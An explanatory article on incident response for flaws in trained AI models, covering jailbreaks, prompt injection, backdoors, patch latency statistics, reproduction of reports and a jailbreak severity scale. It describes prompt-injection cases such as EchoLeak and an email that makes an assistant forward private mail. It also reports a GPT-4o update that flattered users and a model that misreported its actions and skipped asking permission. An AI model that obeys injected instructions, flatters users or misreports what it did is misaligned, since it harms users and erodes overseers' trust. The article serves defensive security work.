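# Fixing vulnerabilities in trained AI models: incident response, patch speed and disclosure

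## What a flaw in a trained model is and how the time to fix it is measured

A trained AI model is software whose behaviour comes mainly from data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. During training, a computer adjusts many numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples or earn high scores. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT have billions of weights. Like other software, trained models have faults that people can exploit, and developers often have to deal with those faults while the public is using the product.

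An ordinary programming error, such as a failure to check the length of an input, has a specific location in the code. Once a programmer corrects it there, every copy that receives the new code is free of the error. A learned behaviour has no such location. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions whenever someone words the request in an unusual way, that tendency depends on billions of weights that also produce its grammar and arithmetic, and nobody can point to the few that need changing.

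Developers therefore use less precise tools. One is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains ChatGPT's models on ideal answers, then scores the responses they produce and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This can make an unwanted behaviour rarer but does not guarantee that it is gone. Another tool, which leaves the weights unchanged, is a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

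Security specialists call this the difference between a fix and a mitigation. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) define a fix as a patch that removes the vulnerable code, or the retirement of the whole system. A mitigation reduces the impact but leaves the vulnerable code in place. They define a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy", without mentioning code. Similarly, a model flaw is a reproducible way in which a trained model violates its developer's security or safety requirements, whether or not any program code is wrong. This excludes one-off errors, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong.

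### The main kinds of flaw

The oldest kind of flaw lets misleading inputs fool classifiers, the models that sort images, files or messages into categories. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists altered stop signs that image classifiers read as speed limits, and a universal method for evading a commercial malware detector made by Cylance. Criminals tend to use cruder methods than researchers. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of somebody else.

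An attacker can put a backdoor in a model during training by planting doctored examples in the data or tampering with the model itself. The model then behaves normally until a trigger appears. For example, a road-sign classifier might identify every sign correctly except those with a particular sticker. Ordinary testing would probably miss this because the test images do not have the sticker.

Two kinds of flaw are particular to language models. A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might forward private messages because one of the emails contained an instruction to do so. One anonymous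 respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, called this an architectural flaw because the model processes all prompts in the same way, whether they come from an administrator or a user, so only safeguards outside the model can help. Another respondent said the vulnerability lies in the surrounding system and with whoever deploys it, not in the model. Under either view, the developer would respond to prompt injection in much the same way, by working on the software around the model.

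Models can also leak their training data. A language model trained on scraped web pages may reproduce a private person's address in response to certain prompts, even without access to a database that contains it.

Finally, a developer can introduce harmful behaviour through an update, without any attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. In September 2026 the company caught a comparable problem before release. In *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, Pearl (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal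 report that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but was worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before acting.

AI products also contain ordinary programming errors, such as a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a library for building models. Spring and colleagues see no difficulty in handling the overflow by the usual methods.

### How model flaws differ from ordinary vulnerabilities

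Spring and colleagues wrote mostly about cases where the usual methods do not fit. They worked at the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerability reports. In two thought experiments, they considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers, the public serial numbers that security teams use to track software vulnerabilities. They followed the consequences through six services that security teams provide: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response.

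The first experiment assigns the identifier to an algorithm. The center had already published a note warning that attackers can force arbitrary mistakes on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights. When Spring and colleagues tried to score the severity of this flaw, they got 10.0 out of 10, because scorers must assume a reasonable worst case and an algorithm might end up steering a car. They doubted the score meant much. Gradient descent also has no vendor to notify. The numbering rules seemed to support assigning an identifier, but several of the center's own analysts thought the problem was a category of weakness rather than a single vulnerability, partly because the only known remedy was to put other defences around the model.

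The second experiment gives the identifier to a particular trained model. Its example is a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides the wearer from two well-known object detectors. The narrower target allows more useful advice. For example, an operator could add infrared cameras, because a pattern that also fools a heat sensor is much harder to make. But every model known at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so every release would have open identifiers from its first day. "We do not know what lines of code to change," Spring and colleagues wrote. They found one real entry that resembled their hypothetical, a 2019 vulnerability in Apple's Face ID. Apple said it had fixed the vulnerability by improving the machine learning models, but gave no details.

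They ended without recommending for or against identifiers. Their most useful observation about the speed of repair is that response, the last of the six services, depends on having something to apply. An administrator may have nothing to install even when a flaw has a number, a severity score and a list of affected products.

Two years later Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), named four differences from ordinary vulnerabilities:

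- **Patching is harder.** The winning entry in one competition to protect image classifiers from subtle noise cut their accuracy from 79% to 62% and needed extra training on over a billion images. The same kind of noise still worked more than half the time.
- **Many systems will stay vulnerable.** The vendor may know about a flaw and leave it. OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3, an earlier language model, and judged it not serious enough to justify an estimated $4.6 million of retraining. A defence can also open another hole: one that stops attackers hiding a tank in an image may make it easier to add a tank that is not there.
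- **A flaw can be specific to one user.** A phone's face recognition adapts to its owner, so an image that fools one phone may fail on the next. Security teams can no longer tell who is at risk from a version number.
- **Demonstration attacks are less useful in practice.** A pattern painted on a missile launcher has to fool the detector in every frame, from every angle and in every light.

The first two differences have held up well, though they are matters of degree. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, note that researchers have studied images that mislead models for over a decade and made little progress in making models robust to them, whereas small code changes often fix a software vulnerability. They also point out that conventional computing has problems that can't be patched. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and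 neither does the insecure protocol that routes traffic across the internet. For both, the industry patches specific attacks where it can and makes the rest harder to carry out.

The third difference matters less for hosted chatbots, where a developer can replace the model for everyone at once, and more for models that customers fine-tune themselves. The fourth is the most outdated, because a jailbreak is text that anyone can copy, and it doesn't depend on paint or a camera angle. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) drew its test prompts partly from Reddit and Discord.

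### The stages of patch latency

Patch latency is the time from the first report of a flaw until users are protected from it. Dividing it into stages shows where the time was spent.

| Stage | It ends when |
|---|---|
| Report | the developer has a description of the flaw |
| Confirmation | staff have reproduced it and agree that it breaks a requirement |
| Mitigation | a filter, a new instruction or a disabled feature reduces the harm |
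| Repair | a changed model or changed code removes or weakens the cause |
| Validation | tests show that the flaw is rarer and that nothing important has broken |
| Release | the new version is available |
| Adoption | users are running it |

The order can vary, and some stages may never happen. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in applications built on AI models, distinguishes between reports that developers left unanswered, reports that got a reply but no corrective work, and reports that led to a mitigation. It then judges each mitigation by whether the vulnerability remains exploitable. This is a sensible standard, and a developer's reply should not count as the end of the time to fix.

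The comparison with software is weakest at the repair stage. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, suggests as a provocative simplification that traditional bug reports go to software engineers and AI ones go to data scientists. It leaves open how a data scientist would "patch" anything, perhaps by retraining. Ordinary software vendors at least work to known deadlines. For example, the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability disclosure programme, allows 120 days, according to *SoK* (2026).

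The GPT-4o episode shows the stages at their fastest. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it on Friday. By Sunday staff had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they made a first mitigation by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday they started a rollback, returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, counted from the start of the rollout because the company gives no date for the first complaint.

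OpenAI acted quickly because it could restore a good earlier version instead of repairing the flawed one, and because it controlled every copy in ChatGPT. Neither condition is typical. If a jailbreak also works on the previous version, restoring that version doesn't remove the flaw, and if people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't replace their copies.

### What "fixed" means, and how to count exposure

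For most software vulnerabilities, "fixed" means that the cause is gone and the attack no longer works, but for a model it usually means that the attack succeeds less often. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, the same 73 jailbreak prompts produced 49 unsafe responses from one small model, 36 from a second and 8 from a third. Each model timed out on 18 to 20 of the prompts, so the failure rates depend on whether timeouts are counted. The first model's failure rate is 67% across all 73 prompts and 92% across the 53 it completed.

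So two things matter about a fix: when it reaches people, and how much of the attack survives it. One formula combines them. Exposure over T days is

E = ∫₀ᵀ [u(t)·s₀ + (1 − u(t))·s₁] dt

where u(t) is the share of users who do not yet have the fix on day t, s₀ is the attack's success rate before the fix and s₁ its success rate afterwards. The unit is days of full exposure for the average user. A day on which everyone is unprotected against an attack that always works adds 1.

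In an invented example, an attack always works (s₀ = 1) until the developer responds. One developer spends 50 days on a complete fix (s₁ = 0), which reaches everyone on day 50, so exposure stays at 50 from then on. A second developer installs a filter on day 5 that still lets through 30% of attacks (s₁ = 0.3). Exposure by day T is then 5 + 0.3(T − 5), which comes to 18.5 on day 50 and 113 after a year. The filter has the lower total until day 155, when 0.3(T − 5) = 45 and the two are level, and the complete fix has the lower total after that.

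A developer can also do both. If it releases a filter on day 5 and the complete fix on day 50, exposure reaches 18.5 and stays there. Slow adoption increases exposure: with no filter, and with users installing the complete fix at a steady rate over the 60 days after its release, exposure is 80 instead of 50.

The result depends heavily on whether success is counted per attempt or over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. With that figure as s₁, the filter loses its lead around day 51 instead of day 155. Limiting repeated attempts would therefore help considerably on its own.

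Attackers also adapt to defences. Vassilev and colleagues describe work in which researchers designed new attacks for specific defences and bypassed 13 of them. A developer who tests a filter only against the prompts in the original report will probably measure an s₁ that is too low.

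## How fast conventional software is patched

Software companies have been fixing vulnerabilities for decades, and there is plenty of data on how long vendors take to produce a fix after a vulnerability is reported, how long users take to install it, and how long attackers take to exploit the vulnerability once it is public. The first two intervals together make up patch latency. The harm from this latency depends on how quickly attackers act, because a slow patch does little damage if nobody exploits the vulnerability before the fix is installed.

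In *SoK*, Amine Lbath and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland measured how long vendors took to fix vulnerabilities and how soon attacks followed disclosure. They wanted to know whether AI bug-finding systems had changed either interval by November 2026. They analysed 304,028 CVE records published since 2018, Chrome's public bug tracker, lists of known attacks and published exploit code, and 1,417 advisories sampled from the Zero Day Initiative's 14,738.

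### From report to fix

The Zero Day Initiative publishes the date of each report and each release. For vulnerabilities that vendors fixed, the median time between the two dates was 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter has the highest median in the series, 148 days, but its data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

These medians are just below the programme's 120-day deadline, which suggests many vendors use most of the time available. A 90-day deadline is more common. During that time, the finder keeps the details private so that the vendor can release a fix first. This arrangement assumes that nobody else is likely to find the same vulnerability in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days (vulnerabilities the vendor does not yet know about) each year. At that rate, the chance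 of rediscovery within 90 days is only about 1.4%.

Chrome is patched considerably faster. The median time to fix a bug reported by an outsider was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Bugs whose reports named an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days. It isn't clear why, but those bugs may have been easier to fix, or the reports may have included better evidence.

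All of these medians leave out reports that nobody fixed. That omission matters a lot, because the share of reports that lead to a fix varies enormously between programmes:

| Programme | How it delivers reports | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing (2021) | Inside the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero, Google researchers (2019–2021) | Selected reports to outside maintainers | 376 | 93% |
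| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent (to October 2026) | Selected reports to outside maintainers | 87 | 94% |
| syzbot, automated testing of Linux (2019–2023) | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet, run by Trail of Bits (to November 2026) | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm (to November 2026) | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly (to November 2026) | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
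| XBOW, an AI agent (to June 2025) | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of the reports that arrived in bulk from outside. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the method of delivery may not cause the difference. Some of the 2026 reports are recent, and maintainers may still fix them. But syzbot's low share of fixed reports predates AI bug-finding, which suggests that maintainers were already short of time before language models increased the number of reports.

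### From fix to installation

A patch protects a system only after it is installed. The telecommunications company Verizon tracks this in a yearly study of security incidents. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. According to the *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), organisations took a median of 43 days to fully resolve a critical vulnerability, up from 32 days a year earlier. They fully remediated only 26% of critical vulnerabilities, down from 38%.

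"Critical" here means listed in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains. Attackers have already used these flaws, so one would expect organisations to patch them first. The slowdown is partly due to workload. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that, across the more than 13,000 organisations in the full study, the median number of catalogued vulnerabilities an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

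The 43-day figure depends on what counts as resolved. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports a median of only 9 days from detection to closure, unchanged from before. Abbasi works for Qualys, the security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion remediation records. The figures most likely differ because Qualys counts each instance of a vulnerability separately, while Verizon measures how long an organisation takes to deal with all of them. A company that patches most of its laptops in a week but finds a forgotten server in the second month would look fast by Qualys's measure and slow by Verizon's, even though that server may be all an attacker needs.

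A median closure time can also hide the instances that never close. Abbasi reports that 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the vulnerability, up from 27% the year before, and that about 9% remained open with no sign of closing. The total number of instances had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that manual patching cannot keep up and that organisations need automated remediation. Qualys promotes its own system for this, so some scepticism about the remedy is reasonable, but the growing backlog is a problem regardless of how it is solved.

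Automatic updates have a longer record in consumer software. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, compared four browsers using Google's web server logs, which record the version of each browser that requests a page. Chrome updated itself silently, while Opera required a full reinstallation. Frei (2009) reported in his summary, *New Browser Security Paper*, that 97% of Chrome users had the latest version 21 days after its release, compared with 85% for Firefox. These figures exclude people who had stayed on an older major version of the browser.

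*The Attack of the Clones*, a later study of browsers, media players and document readers by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, found a smaller advantage for silent updates. Lbath and colleagues report that, in its data on 8.4 million vulnerable hosts, even silent updates took 27 days to patch half of the machines, against 41 days for manual updates. Company networks can be slower still. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which a patch for client software could take more than six months to reach 90% of an enterprise's machines.

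Some of this delay is deliberate. Dumitraș (2015) describes a conflict between security, which requires shortening the time users are exposed, and reliability, which requires not breaking other software that depends on the updated program. An organisation that tests a patch for two weeks before installing it accepts longer exposure to reduce the risk of breaking something.

These figures imply that a typical vulnerability takes four or five months to patch. The vendor takes roughly 100 days to release a fix, and an organisation takes another 40 to install it everywhere. The estimate is rough because the medians come from different sets of vulnerabilities and medians do not strictly add. A Chrome user probably waits about two months at most for a typical fix.

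### From disclosure to attack

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, estimates the average time from the release of a patch to the first observed attack. Its estimate fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023 (Lbath and colleagues), −1 day in 2024 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*) and −7 days in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The negative figures mean that, on average, the first attack came before the patch.

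The average can be negative because some attacks begin before the patch exists, and those count as negative numbers of days. Suppose attackers exploit three vulnerabilities 2, 5 and 10 days after their patches, and a fourth 45 days before its patch. The mean is

(2 + 5 + 10 − 45) / 4 = −7 days

although three of the four attacks came after the patch, and the median is 3.5 days after it. Kutscher interprets the −7 as meaning that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That may well be true, but the mean can't establish it, since a few long-running secret attacks would have the same effect. Such attacks do happen. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure.

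Patching can still help when the average is negative. Help Net Security describes a vulnerability in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups of attackers exploited before the patch and three more exploited afterwards. Prompt installation could have stopped the later groups.

CISA's catalogue, by contrast, shows no trend in listing speed from 2022 to 2026. Lbath and colleagues measured the time between a vulnerability's CVE record and its CISA listing, for vulnerabilities listed within 90 days of their records. The median was 2 to 5 days in every year, and CISA listed 24 to 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the record.

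The two sources can both be right. CISA's date is when it listed a vulnerability, after it had reliable evidence of an attack, rather than when the attack began. If attackers secretly use a vulnerability for two months before it is disclosed, the catalogue may show a gap of about zero. The catalogue therefore misses the long secret attacks that lower Mandiant's mean, and they would barely affect a median anyway. It should be better at showing whether attacks that follow disclosure are starting sooner. It shows no change there, though a median of 2 to 5 days has little room to fall, and the 2026 data only cover records published up to mid-July.

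The fastest known cases are much faster than the median. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for browser engines within hours, starting from public patches. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream says his team saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after disclosure and use it against government customers. Even the slower figure of 2 to 5 days is far shorter than the 43 days a typical organisation takes to finish patching. Before AI sped anything up, organisations were already too slow to install patches for vulnerabilities that attackers want to use.

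### When a software fix fails

Software patches don't always work either. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which did not fully remove the vulnerability. An incomplete fix can be worse than a late one in some respects, because administrators who install it will reasonably think they are safe.

*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) identifies three common causes of incomplete fixes. The developer may repair the symptom of a crash but miss what produced it, correct one module but overlook similar modules with the same mistake, or introduce a new error with the repair. An algorithm that searched for code resembling past fixes found two further cases of the second kind in the kernel. When fixes are incomplete, everyone downstream may need several patches to close one vulnerability. Qi, Li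 and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, note that analysing and applying multiple patches remains difficult.

A patch can also remove the vulnerability but break something else. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which software projects accepted 65% of automated security updates to the outside components they use, and 3% broke the build, meaning the software no longer compiled or passed its automatic checks. In the Defense Factory, a pipeline in which OpenAI's AI agents write and check patches for partner organisations, the rollback rate was 0.53%. A low rollback rate is encouraging, but it mostly reflects breakage that somebody noticed, and an incomplete fix can go unnoticed for years.

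However, the 7% is a rate of mistakes, which programmers can usually correct once they notice them. It is not comparable to the share of jailbreak attempts that still succeed after a developer retrains a model.

### What the 2026 surge has changed

Organisations published 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 published in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July, which Axios reports was a record.

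AI is probably responsible for much of this, but the records don't show how much. The number that list an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, which is still under 3% of the total. Most records list no tool, so the true share is higher. Changes in who publishes the records provide some indirect evidence of AI's role. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties such as researchers and bug bounty programmes rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most from AI bug-finding so far. First-time finders also received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025, which suggests that finding a vulnerability now takes less experience.

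The share of records rated critical or high severity rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, so the new records are not mainly trivial bugs. Where the age of the code is known, severe bugs at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. That age is known for most Linux kernel records but only 2 to 3% of the others, so the increase in old bugs may not hold for all software.

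More records do not necessarily mean more danger. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Jerry Gamblin of the firm Empirical Security pointed out that CVE is a naming system, and that only a small fraction of published vulnerabilities require urgent action. Other participants were more concerned about the labour of handling false positives, duplicates and long AI-written reports that take time to assess even when the finding is real. Ken Williams of Broadcom said companies may find a vulnerability internally and then receive an outside report of it months later.

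AI can also help with repairs. Chris Nims of Capital One told the forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them. The usual time to fix in the Zero Day Initiative's data has not shortened so far, but those data are poorly suited to detecting any effect of AI fixes because no advisory in the sample credits an AI system. Lbath and colleagues suggest that the intervals may be unchanged because defenders have absorbed more findings, and more severe ones, at the same pace, or because attackers are not yet using AI at scale or in ways the catalogues capture. They say the records are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

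The 90-day norm may change before the medians do. If many people can run similar AI tools on the same code, the 5.7% annual rediscovery estimate is probably much too low. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language widely used for websites, within six weeks of each other, and attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended. The Linux kernel's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

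## Receiving a report, reproducing the flaw and rating its severity

When a software company receives a vulnerability report, its engineers usually begin by repeating the steps in it. If the program fails in the same way, the report is correct, and the same test will later show whether the patch works. As Microsoft points out, this routine is unreliable for AI, because a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow. So before a developer can accept or dismiss a report of a model flaw, it needs more information from the person who reported it and has to make more attempts to reproduce it.

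Some findings come from the developer's own monitoring rather than from outsiders. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then gives the kind of harm, whether it refused, and a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate would still produce 10,000 false flags in a million harmless conversations, so staff need the priority score to decide what to read first.

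### What a usable report contains

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists the data that an organisation should log so that it can investigate an incident later. The coalition is an industry group, and its list is meant for companies that run AI systems, but an outside researcher's report needs much the same contents:

| Item | Why the developer needs it |
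|---|---|
| Model name and version | Another version may behave differently |
| System prompt and settings | Settings such as temperature control how random the output is |
| Full transcript | A jailbreak may depend on messages sent much earlier |
| Retrieved documents and tool calls | The instruction behind a prompt injection may be in a web page or email |
| Raw output | Staff have to judge whether the answer was actually harmful |
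| Time, account and session identifiers | Staff can find the conversation in their own logs |
| Number of attempts and successes | Staff can estimate how often the attack works |

The coalition's log fields don't include the number of attempts, but without it an investigator can't distinguish an attack that worked once in a thousand tries from one that worked every time. The coalition particularly emphasizes raw output, because a model generally won't give the same answer twice and an investigator who has only a summary can't regenerate the original.

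Storing users' prompts creates a privacy problem. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man suggests that organisations keep either a redacted version or a hash (a short code computed from the text), along with the time, user and model. Staff can use a hash to confirm that a prompt in a report matches one in the logs, but they can't recover an unknown prompt from it, so they would struggle to find a flaw that nobody had reported.

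The coalition also advises responders to copy the evidence, including the model's weights, before containing the incident, because quick mitigations often alter what staff are trying to investigate. If someone edits the system prompt without saving the old one, for example, the team may be unable to reproduce the flaw.

### Who is on call

In the coalition's sample plan, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. AI engineers carry out both decisions and run the technical investigation. The commander consults the lawyers before taking a model offline, and the lawyers are accountable for what the company tells the public. The coalition expects organisations to adapt this plan, but agreeing in advance who may switch off a model seems clearly worthwhile, since otherwise people will have to argue about it during the incident.

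Ordinary security staff may not be able to diagnose a model. In its *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities, therefore recommends asking whether an AI specialist is on call. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, very few organisations have a documented plan for what to do if they discover that someone has been exploiting a production assistant through prompt injection for three weeks.

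Two companies are often involved. A bank, for example, might run its customer service chatbot on a model rented from a developer. The coalition makes the developer responsible for the model's robustness and standard guardrails, and the bank responsible for its own prompts, filters and incident detection. The bank may therefore see a flaw first but be unable to change the weights. It can only add a filter and pass the report to the developer, which takes time.

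### Telling a flaw in the weights from one in the application

Staff need to know which part of the product is at fault, because that determines who can repair it. OWASP sorts the warning signs into four layers:

- **Model:** accuracy drops suddenly, behaviour shifts after retraining, or the model file's checksum no longer matches the original.
- **Implementation:** the code or training pipeline changes unexpectedly, or depends on packages from unverified sources.
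- **System:** processors are busy without a legitimate job, or someone transfers large model files.
- **Runtime:** answers contain confidential data, or one source sends many near-identical queries.

These signs are most useful for detecting tampering. They are less useful for a jailbreak, which shows up at runtime but exploits a tendency in weights that nobody has altered. A more direct test is to run the model without the application's system prompt, documents or tools. If it still gives the harmful answer, the tendency is in the model. If it doesn't, engineers can add the components back one at a time until the behaviour returns.

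Sometimes a flaw lies in both the model and the application around it. MathGPT was a prototype that had GPT-3 write Python code to solve maths problems and then ran the code. Researchers found a prompt that made it reveal a secret key stored on the server. OWASP attributes this partly to prompt injection and partly to the application, which ran the model's code without properly isolating it. Better isolation would have protected the key even if the model still wrote malicious code, and an engineer can add isolation without retraining the model.

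EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an attacker to send an email whose hidden instructions could make Copilot leak private data without the recipient clicking anything. The attack relied both on the model following the instructions and on gaps in how Copilot removed links and quirks in SharePoint and Teams. Microsoft patched it, and OWASP reports no compromised customers.

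### Why one failed attempt does not refute a report

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once, staff need

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an attack that succeeds 2% of the time, this gives 148.3, so they need 149 attempts. Someone who tries the prompt once and gets a refusal has learned almost nothing, because 98% of single attempts would fail even if the report were correct. Ten attempts would all fail 82% of the time.

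The number of attempts needed to reproduce an attack rises quickly as the attack becomes less reliable. Staff need 5 attempts for an attack that works half the time, 29 at a 10% success rate and 2,995 at 0.1%. An attack with a 0.1% success rate may still be worth fixing, since an attacker can automate 3,000 attempts as easily as the developer can.

If all n attempts fail, staff can use the same formula to rule out, with 95% confidence, any success rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Twenty failures rule out rates above about 14%. A developer who closes a report as "could not reproduce" after twenty failed attempts may therefore be dismissing an attack that works one time in ten.

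The reporter's figures can be just as uncertain. One success in 50 attempts gives an estimated rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 11%.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and that the conditions match those in the report. At the lowest temperature setting, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so a hundred attempts may provide little more evidence than one. If the developer has updated a filter since the report, failed attempts to reproduce the flaw are evidence about the new filter rather than the flaw, so it makes sense to test the reported version before the current one.

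Someone also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, call this a fundamental and unresolved problem because existing methods rely on poor proxies or a single overall judgement, and often misclassify responses. Their method splits the harmful question into weighted sub-questions, scores the answer to each and combines the scores. This should help identify answers that sound compliant but leave out everything useful.

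Even a good automatic judge is likely to make mistakes over many attempts. If it wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, 149 attempts on a model with no flaw will produce at least one false success about 78% of the time. A person should therefore read every apparent success before the team confirms the flaw.

### Why CVSS fits model behaviour badly

Once staff have confirmed a flaw, they need to decide how urgent it is. Software companies usually start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily someone can exploit the flaw with how much doing so would harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems and their data.

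CVSS works tolerably for a flaw like EchoLeak, which received a 9.3, because the harm was a leak of confidential data. It works badly for a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. The chatbot's data stay private and intact and the service stays online, so a scorer who reads the confidentiality, integrity and availability categories literally records no impact, and the formula gives 0. A scorer who assumes the worst plausible use can reach 10, as Spring and colleagues did for gradient descent. Neither score helps a team decide which report to handle first. CVSS also rates the difficulty of an attack only coarsely and can't record a success rate such as 2%.

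Security teams have complaints about CVSS even for ordinary software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that CVSS measures severity without considering whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability or whether the affected system is exposed. CISA has since replaced CVSS-driven deadlines for US federal agencies with a decision framework that includes such factors. The same objection applies to any score for a jailbreak alone, because jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is very different from using the same jailbreak on an agent with access to production servers.

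### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft alternative in mid-2026, after a reported jailbreak had led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools can already do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
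| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

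The first axis, capability gain, concerns expertise in hacking, while the third, ease of weaponisation, concerns expertise in prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter a week to set up could still give a skilled hacker a new capability.

The scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's examples at CJS-4 is a publicly posted prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack. An example at CJS-0 is a basic attack found in common tutorials.

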